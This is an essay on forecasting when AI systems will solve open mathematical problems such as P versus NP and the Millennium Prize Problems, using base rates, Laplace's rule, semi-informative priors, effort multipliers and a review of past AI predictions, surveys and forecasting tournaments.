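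Still, a first success is evidence, and how much it should count depends on how surprising it was. By Bayes' rule, seeing something you gave a probability of q can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 1/q. For example, if you gave a full solution within a year a 4% chance and a partial result a 50% chance, seeing the partial result can raise your estimate for the full solution to 8% at most. If you had given the partial result only a 5% chance, your estimate could rise as high as 80%. The fallacy is to make the larger jump after a success you half expected.

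Aaronson's reaction to the results of late November 2026 is easier to defend on these terms. AI systems had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI had proved that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he had never expected a lower bound of this kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Such a surprising success justifies a large update, but "not far" doesn't specify a date, and the two problems may differ more in difficulty than he had supposed.

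A first success is also stronger evidence of further ones when the same method can be applied immediately to the next problem. On 10 June 2026, after the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Fortnow described a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium Prize Problems in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). Ninety days later OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as he reported in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A forecaster who had committed the first-step fallacy in June, by taking the disproof as a sign that the harder problems were close, would have been more accurate than Fortnow.

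### From "no known route" to "not for decades"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a task is impossible because one doesn't know how to do it. In the same 1959 paper, Bar-Hillel asked how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel first said that he knew of no program that could choose the right meaning except by an arbitrary rule. A page later he claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could. Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, but he dismissed a universal encyclopedia as "utterly chimerical" because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

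Bar-Hillel was wrong about what was imaginable, but his pessimism about timing held up well. Macklovitch (1996) chose the title *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) cites studies from 2018 and 2020 in which machines matched human translators on some measures, but it still finds serious errors where a sentence depends on common sense. Those systems were neural networks that had learned from data. Bar-Hillel had mentioned learning machines in 1962 but called speculation about using them for translation premature at best, and it remained premature for decades.

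The rule of thumb has some merit, because when nobody can see a route, someone has to find one before anyone can follow it, and that usually takes time. Fortnow's pessimism about P versus NP has a further basis. A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every fast algorithm, including very strange ones. Gasarch's example is an "algorithm" that looks for a large group of mutual friends in a network by comparing the eigenvalues of a matrix at prime-numbered positions. It doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others. The only general way we know to handle fast algorithms is to simulate them, and a theorem shows that simulation and the standard argument that goes with it cannot settle the question. This theorem is much better evidence of difficulty than a lack of ideas, because it rules out the obvious methods.

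One reader of Computational Complexity objected that Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem, that no program can always tell whether another program will stop, also excludes infinitely many algorithms, yet has a simple proof. Another answered that excluding only the fast ones is harder. Both are right, so having to exclude infinitely many algorithms doesn't by itself show that a proof is far away.

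How much "no known route" should lower a forecast depends on how often solutions arrive without a visible route. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you start with a 10% chance that someone will solve a problem within a year, and that when no solution is coming within a year, experts see no route 90% of the time. If only one solution in ten takes the experts by surprise, learning that they see no route cuts your 10% to about 1%. If half of all solutions do, it cuts it only to about 6%. Surprise solutions have become more common. Aaronson describes old questions suddenly getting answers in place of the usual "drip-drip-drip of clues".

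Fortnow's own predictions suggest that the rule is becoming less reliable. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he judged that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove several standard assumptions soon. One was the strong exponential time hypothesis. Ten years later, the OpenAI model disproved it by refuting the weaker hypothesis that it implies. In 2022 he wrote that AI was "a long way" from filling in the details of his proofs and checking them. He later conceded in Computational Complexity that within five years it was finding the proofs itself. His remark about the chasm held for three months. Three predictions by one person about different things don't establish a trend, but they have led him to stop predicting what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP.

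On 3 December 2026 he repeated that he would not see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". The lack of good approaches supports a low probability of a proof in the next few years. It supports a claim about a whole lifetime much less, because many problems that AI solved in 2026 had also lacked good approaches.

### Does fast progress make up the difference?

The obvious reply is that AI could solve the problem and is improving very quickly, so it will solve it soon. Patrick, a reader of Computational Complexity, argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. Anyone confident that AI will not settle P versus NP must then, he argued, be just as confident that people would not have settled it in hundreds of years.

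Another invented example separates the two premises. Suppose that P(S) is 0.9, and that if S is true, each year's worth of ordinary human research has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. Suppose also that AI will do 300 years' worth of that research next year.

| | P(S) = 0.9 | S certain |
|---|---|---|
| One year's worth of research | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 300 years' worth of research | 23% | 26% |

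Becoming certain of S multiplies the forecast by about 1.1, while the premise about progress multiplies it by more than 250.

Even that premise isn't enough without the assumption that a year's worth of research has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. If the chance is only 0.001%, 300 years' worth gives 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that a year of AI research is as useful for this problem as a year of human research. Fortnow denies this for P versus NP, comparing the use of language models on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". More cavemen would not help if they lack metallurgy. Patrick answers that mathematicians have often developed the missing tools along the way. They eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

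People also disagree about how long fast progress will last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, describes this dispute for one hard task, automating AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues from mathematics, where models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. He expects similarly fast progress in AI research soon. The writer Ramez Naam replies that returns diminish, so further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. They could all agree that an AI can in principle do AI research and still disagree by decades about when it will.

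## What does the age of an open problem tell us?

To predict when someone will solve a problem, forecasters often start with how long similar problems have taken. This gives them a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For open problems, the most useful base rate is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that someone solves a problem that is still open.

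The simplest way to estimate a hazard rate is to divide the number of solutions by the total time the problems spent open. The seven Millennium Prize Problems can serve as a reference class. Perelman solved one after about three years, and the other six stayed open from 2000 to the end of 2025. That is one solution in about 157 problem-years, or 0.6% a year for each problem. But a rate based on one solution is very uncertain. A larger class would give a steadier estimate, though its members would resemble the Millennium problems less.

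### How long conjectures have lasted

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it was no longer open, when it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that about half were still open a century after they were proposed. The best-fitting curve had a half-life of 117 years.

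Many of the conjectures in such a study are unsolved, so nobody knows how long they will stay open. To account for this, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, which counts each open conjecture up to the age it has reached. Suppose someone solved one of ten conjectures when it was 10 years old. The estimated share still open after 10 years is 9/10. The next conjecture to be solved was 40 years old, and only six conjectures, including that one, had reached that age unsolved. The estimated share still open after 40 years is then 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%.

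If the half-life is H years, the chance that a conjecture is still open after another t years is 2^(−t/H). With H = 100:

- The chance of a solution within one year is 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.7%.
- The chance within five years is 1 − 2^(−5/100), or about 3.4%.
- The chance that at least one of six such problems falls within a year is 1 − 2^(−6/100), or about 4%, if the six are independent.

A curve of this shape has a constant hazard, so a problem's age would not help predict when it will be solved. A 200-year-old conjecture would be exactly as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week.

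Bergal warns that several biases probably distort the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the hazard look too high. Very recent solutions are also easy to remember. But some conjectures may have become notable because they were especially hard, so the hazard for ordinary problems could be higher than the list suggests. This bias matters less when forecasting a famous problem, which has been through the same selection. The data also include few points from the latter hundred years.

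Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used another Wikipedia list, with 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones, to check an estimate in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. That estimate was based on 18 problems, all of them solved, so it left out every problem that was taking longer. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the hypothesis that an open conjecture has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, in which case half would be solved within about 69 years. But they thought the data too poor for a firm conclusion, because many conjectures were missing and the number of mathematicians had grown so much.

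Their own best guess was a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A hazard of 1% a year gives the same figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem (1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%). But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. At the same hazard, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

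A constant hazard makes age irrelevant only if we already know the hazard. If we don't, a long failure is evidence that it is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to learn from such a record in the simplest case. Suppose that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N failures, large values of p have become implausible, and the expected chance of success in the next trial is

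1/(N + 2).

By the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 full years, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1/168 (0.6%) chance of being solved that year. P versus NP had been open for 54, which gave it a 1/56 (1.8%) chance. The second estimate is three times the first because P versus NP is the younger problem, and neither estimate depends on what the problem is about.

The answer can also depend on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%. They recommend a formula that avoids this choice. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that it happens within the next t years is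 t/(T + t), or 50% in this example. The formula gives 5/171, or 2.9%, for the Riemann hypothesis over the five years from 2026, close to the 3.4% from the AI Impacts half-life.

Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, listed 206 open conjectures with their ages and used the rule to predict how many mathematicians would solve. The 90% ranges were 6 to 16 within three years and 11 to 24 within five. The five-year period runs until January 2028, so it includes the AI proofs of 2026. One reader noted that whatever speeds up the solution of one conjecture probably speeds up others too, so the test is closer to a single observation than to 206 separate ones.

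### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has a worse problem at the start of a project, when there have been no failures yet. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for an ambitious research project. Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, and used only the effort so far, the lack of success and the record of other kinds of project.

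His method has four inputs:

1. The start time is when serious attempts began. He mainly used 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field.
2. The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research effort.
3. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt.
4. The number of "virtual successes" sets how firmly to hold that starting estimate. With more of them, failures lower it more slowly.

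If the first trial has a 1/K chance of success, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(K + n/v) chance, where v is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the case where K = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice was K = 300 and v = 1. With these values, 64 years without success lowered the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%.

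To choose K, Davidson looked at four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build and the AI Impacts conjectures. He converted the conjectures' record to a chance of about 1/170 a year. He considered this the best data of the four but the least relevant to AGI, though it is much more relevant to a famous conjecture. With K = 170 and v = 1, 166 years of failure to resolve the Riemann hypothesis give a chance of 1/336, or 0.3%, that it will be resolved in 2026. That is half of what Laplace's rule gives, because the estimate starts low, at 1/170, and the years of failure lower it further.

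The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. A value of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/1000 gives 1.5%. Davidson called all his arguments for choosing the value fairly weak, and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to.

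That objection is too strong. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years, and a person can have a view about that without identifying a first trial. The first-trial probability still has to come from judgement.

Davidson also used two other definitions of a trial. When he counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, his central estimate for 2036 doubled to 8%. When he counted increases in the computing used to train the largest systems, it rose to 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later start. His overall estimate, which combined the three definitions and allowed for AGI being impossible, was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. So even before the recent mathematical results, a forecast depended heavily on whether it measured waiting time in years or in effort.

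### When the solver changes

The three methods gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.3% chance of being solved in 2026. Its solution that year would not by itself show that the methods were wrong, since events with a 0.7% chance do happen. But the Navier–Stokes problem was also solved that year. If each of the six remaining Millennium problems had an independent 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of two or more being solved in that year would be about 1 in 1,400. A rise in the hazard for all six at once is a much more plausible explanation.

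Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. If both grew together, the attention each conjecture received may have stayed roughly the same. The historical record can therefore help us estimate how often problems are solved with ordinary human effort, but it is little help in predicting what happens when effort increases a hundredfold.

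Age is also a poor measure of how much effort a problem has received. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of problems chosen by Bloom, notes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. Such a problem may be 50 years old but have received only a few weeks of work. The unsolved problems on the site then began to attract people such as Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had taken six months off to do mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026), so their chance of being solved in a given year could rise even without AI.

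Recorded ages can be wrong too. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) used a language model to find 717 open problems named in papers that made substantial use of AI. The oldest problem it lists as fully resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, from 1913, but Trygve Nagell had already proved it in 1948.

### Hazard per unit of effort

A better model ties the hazard to effort. Let one unit be the useful work that people do on a problem in an ordinary year without AI. If each unit has the same chance of success, a half-life of 100 years becomes a half-life of 100 units, and

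P(solved) = 1 − 2^(−E/100),

where E is the number of units that people and machines put in from now on. In an ordinary year E is 1, and the formula gives the familiar 0.7%. If AI multiplies the effort by 100, one year supplies 100 units and the chance is 50%. The half-life has fallen from 100 years to one.

| Effort multiplier | Half-life | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
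| 1 | 100 years | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10 years | 6.7% | 29% |
| 100 | 1 year | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | about 5 weeks | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The choice of base rate matters much less than this. Replacing the 100-year half-life with Hisano and Sornette's 69 years changes the first figure in the table to 1.0%, and using AI Impacts' fitted 117 years changes it to 0.6%.

The model assumes that the hundredth unit of work in a year is as useful as the first, but it may be less useful because many copies of an AI can repeat the same failed idea. Davidson's researcher-year trials allow for diminishing returns, because each 1% increase in the total effort so far has the same chance of success. Suppose that people have worked steadily on a problem for 100 years, so that one more ordinary year adds 1%, and that the half-life is 100 such trials. A year with 100 times the usual work then doubles the total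 effort, which amounts to only 70 trials. The chance of a solution in that year is 38%, compared with 50% in the simpler model. After ten such years it is 81%, compared with 99.9%. Diminishing returns delay the solution, but a multiplier of 100 still gives a very different forecast from a multiplier of 1.

### Where the multiplier could come from

One source for the multiplier is how much faster people work with AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians doing in a day what used to take them weeks or months. If one day replaces between two weeks and three months of working days, the multiplier is roughly 10 to 60. But people knew how to finish that work, and the speed-up may not carry over to a problem on which everyone is stuck. If Fortnow is right about P versus NP, the multiplier for that problem could be close to zero.

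Another approach is to estimate the effort that a particular problem needs. For the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors guess how long the best-suited mathematician would have to work full-time to have a 50% chance of success. Their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Such a guess is a half-life measured in effort. If it is five years, and an AI can do the equivalent of one year of that mathematician's work each month, the chance of a solution reaches 50% after five months. However, the contributors have not solved the problems, so their guesses may be very wrong.

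A third approach estimates the multiplier from the number of problems that are solved. The forecasting question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses the 129 conjectures listed as open on Wikipedia on 1 August 2025. At a rate of 0.7% a year, about one of them would be solved each year. A multiplier of 10 would raise that to about nine, and a multiplier of 100 to about 64, so one year's count would distinguish these multipliers quite well. A smaller set would give a much less precise estimate. If two out of six problems were solved in a year, the best-fitting multiplier would be about 58, but anything from about 9 to 190 would be reasonably consistent with the result. An average also hides differences between problems, and the ones that suit AI will tend to be solved first.

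A forecaster who is unsure of the multiplier should average the forecasts for each possible value. If you give equal weight to multipliers of 1, 10 and 100 for some problem, your chance of a solution within a year is the average of 0.7%, 6.7% and 50%, which is 19%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the multiplier of 100, so someone who rules out that value would forecast about 4%, even if they agree with you on everything else, including the base rate.

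If the year passes without a solution, the weight on a multiplier of 100 drops from 33% to 21%, and your chance for the following year falls from 19% to 13%. Under Laplace's rule, one more year of failure would only have lowered the chance for a 166-year-old problem from 1/168 to 1/169. A forecaster can therefore learn more from how long ago capable AI systems began to work seriously on a problem than from the problem's full age.

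## How accurate were predictions before 2026?

The effort multiplier in such a forecast depends largely on someone's judgement about AI. Experts have published judgements like this since the 1950s, and we can check some of them because the dates they predicted have passed.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech that he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version, contains four predictions for the next ten years. Two of them were that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and that a computer would be the world chess champion.

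Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of Simon and Newell's reasoning. They admitted that successful programs of the right kind were "still very few", but they had written one of them, the Logic Theory Machine, with J. C. Shaw. They gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. It proved 38, one with a more elegant proof than the original, according to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. They based their ten-year forecast on such results and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarises his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

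Ten years later, computers had done little that fit the prediction. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* explains that the Logic Theory Machine managed a few simple theorems before its searches became far too slow. Computers had established some new facts by calculation, such as the two record-breaking prime numbers that Alexander Hurwitz found in a single session on an IBM machine in 1961. A proof that a particular number is prime is a theorem of a sort, but few mathematicians would call it important.

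In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check about 1,500 configurations, which took about 1,200 hours. The theorem is important, but people had conjectured it in the 19th century, and Appel and Haken devised the proof. This is the third of the five grades of contribution because the computer carried out one step in a larger human argument.

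The Robbins conjecture, that a certain set of algebraic rules gives the ordinary algebra of logic, went unproved for 60 years. In 1996 a program called EQP proved it in about eight days. People had already shown that either of two simpler conditions would be enough, and EQP proved that one of them holds. This result belongs in the fourth grade, a solution with human direction.

Whether the Robbins proof fulfilled the prediction depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. Colton, writing in the early 2000s, takes "discover" to mean that the computer must come up with the theorem as well as the proof. He concludes that no computer had yet done both for a theorem that mathematicians accept as important. If discovering the proof is enough and the Robbins conjecture is important, the prediction came true 29 years late.

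By a stricter standard of importance, the mathematics prediction might not have come true until 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. One of the mathematicians in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and thought that no earlier AI proof came close. By that standard the prediction was 59 years late, and Erdős had still supplied the question. The chess prediction is easier to score. It took 40 years to come true instead of ten, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

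### Ninety-five predicted dates

Simon and Newell's mistake may not be typical, since it is famous partly for its size. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year.

Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have none of these advantages unless they create them, for instance by making interim predictions. The lack of feedback is especially damaging, because someone who predicts an event 20 years away may wait most of a career to find out how good the prediction was.

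Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict, and Armstrong and Sotala said predictions about it need much larger error bars. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, whose age they took as a hint that it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule would have given about an 8% chance of a solution within those 14 years, so the hint was reasonable given the evidence they used.

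The paper's best-known finding, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, appears to come from a misread column in the data. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. AI Impacts later noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this entry as "expert".

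As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a layman who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. People working on artificial general intelligence put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups appear to differ, though the data are sparse. People who choose to work on general AI may be better informed about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic. We can't tell which from these percentages.

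The error does not affect the reasons for expecting poor judgement, or the disagreement among the predictions, where gaps of 50 years were common. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away also still appears in every group except "everyone else". The original paper also reported that 15 failed predictions showed the same pattern as the rest. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed by then, so the failed group leaves out most of the distant dates.

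### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking many researchers the same question at the same time. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each milestone, a respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and averaged the curves.

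Two of the milestones were mathematical. On average, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for young mathematicians, by about 2050. They gave it a 50% chance of being able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, including choosing what to prove, by about 2059. They put the same odds on machines outperforming people at every task only two years later.

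The unit distance disproof was of publishable quality and came ten years after the survey, 33 years before the respondents' 50% date of 2059. One disproof isn't routine, but OpenAI's model solved about 400 open problems a few months later, which is hard to call anything but routine. People still chose the problems, so a strict judge could say that the milestone has not been reached. Even so, the respondents' date was decades too late for the difficult part. This doesn't by itself show that their probabilities were bad, because a 50% date of 2059 allows some chance of success by 2026. Also, only 31 people answered that question.

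The same respondents were too optimistic about folding laundry. They gave AI an even chance of matching a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which describes a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, still lists laundry among the tasks that would require substantial progress in robotics. By then the expected date for AI to win the Putnam had moved earlier, to around the mid-2030s. The researchers still expected AI to take longer to produce publishable theorems and to solve a Millennium problem.

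Survey respondents moved their dates later in one period and earlier in another, so extrapolating the first revision would have given the wrong direction for the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people who had answered a 2016 survey were asked again in 2019, their 50% date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT, the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

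The wording of the question could move the date by even more than this. In 2023 the survey team asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. One possible reason is that the researchers asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

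The answers also depended on how the survey asked for probabilities. Half the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, such as the chance within 20 years, and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities. Both formats describe the same curve, yet for the question about every task, the 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The survey team averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

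Partly for this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. Its example, which combines tasks and occupations, gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad

Researchers in these surveys know about AI but may have little practice at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, brought 80 experts together with 89 superforecasters to discuss their forecasts and try to change each other's minds. Four of its questions about AI have since resolved. Three were about benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), and one was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

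AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
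| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake about language models than four separate mistakes. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. The mistake was still serious, and anyone forecasting several mathematical problems at once could repeat it.

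In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions, although they had been closer on AI. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

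Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Experts underestimated AI again after the Olympiad result. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15,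 and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it sounds, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

### The Metaculus tournament

Most of these examples concern a few striking questions. A tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, allows a more systematic check. In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for the tournament, which offered prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

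To look for bias, Prieto found where each true answer fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, about a tenth of the answers should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. Answers that bunch near the top mean that forecasters expected too little. Across all the questions he found no sign of bias, but this hid opposite errors:

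- On benchmarks, AI systems did better than forecasters expected.
- Computing power and the number of research papers grew less than they expected.
- Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, also came in slightly low, but chance could explain the difference.

Some of these questions are poor measures of AI progress. The computing questions, for example, included the world's top supercomputers, many of which do little AI work. The benchmark result is the most relevant to mathematics, and it agrees with FRI's.

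The forecasts were only a little better than chance. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts over about two years were worse than those over less than one, but that comparison is narrow and can't be used to judge forecasts for 2040.

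When the forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be much too optimistic. In those cases, the true answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges had been the right width, it would have been four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. The forecasters gave too little probability to slow progress, even though they underestimated progress on benchmarks.

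### How much to correct a forecast

No single correction would have improved both Simon and Newell's predictions and the survey's. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, so a forecaster in 2016 might have multiplied every predicted time by four. That would have changed the survey's estimate for publishable theorems from 43 years to about 170, when AI took about ten. A forecaster who instead divided every predicted time by four, based on the survey's error, would have expected Simon and Newell's theorem by 1960.

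A correction is easier to defend when it covers a narrower kind of question. By the end of 2025, the Metaculus tournament and both FRI panels had underestimated AI on tests with answers that a computer can check. This was a good reason to move forecasts for mathematics earlier, though not by any fixed amount, but it didn't justify moving forecasts about laundry or carbon removal.

For most questions, the record of past predictions gives better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it earlier or later. Suppose you give AI a 50% chance of solving some problem within 20 years. If you are 80% confident that this estimate is right to within a factor of four, your range is 5 to 80 years. Assuming a lognormal curve, in which an estimate is as likely to be four times too early as four times too late, the chance of a solution within ten years is about 26%. If you are 80% confident that the estimate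 is right to within a factor of 1.5, the range is 13 to 30 years, and the chance of a solution within ten years is only 1.4%.

The factor of four is a judgement based on two errors that people remember because they were large, but a factor of 1.5 would be hard to justify from this record. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the most likely date while their forecasts for the next ten years differ almost twentyfold, because one of them trusts that date more.

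## Do benchmark scores and trend lines support a date?

Many forecasters would rather extend a trend than rely on judgement. They plot AI benchmark scores against time, extend the line to a high enough score, and read off the date. They have to assume that the trend will continue and decide which score corresponds to the event, such as the solution of an open problem. Even a perfect forecast of the scores gives the wrong date if they choose the wrong score for the event.

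The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, and hours of human work are a meaningful unit outside the test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

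METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

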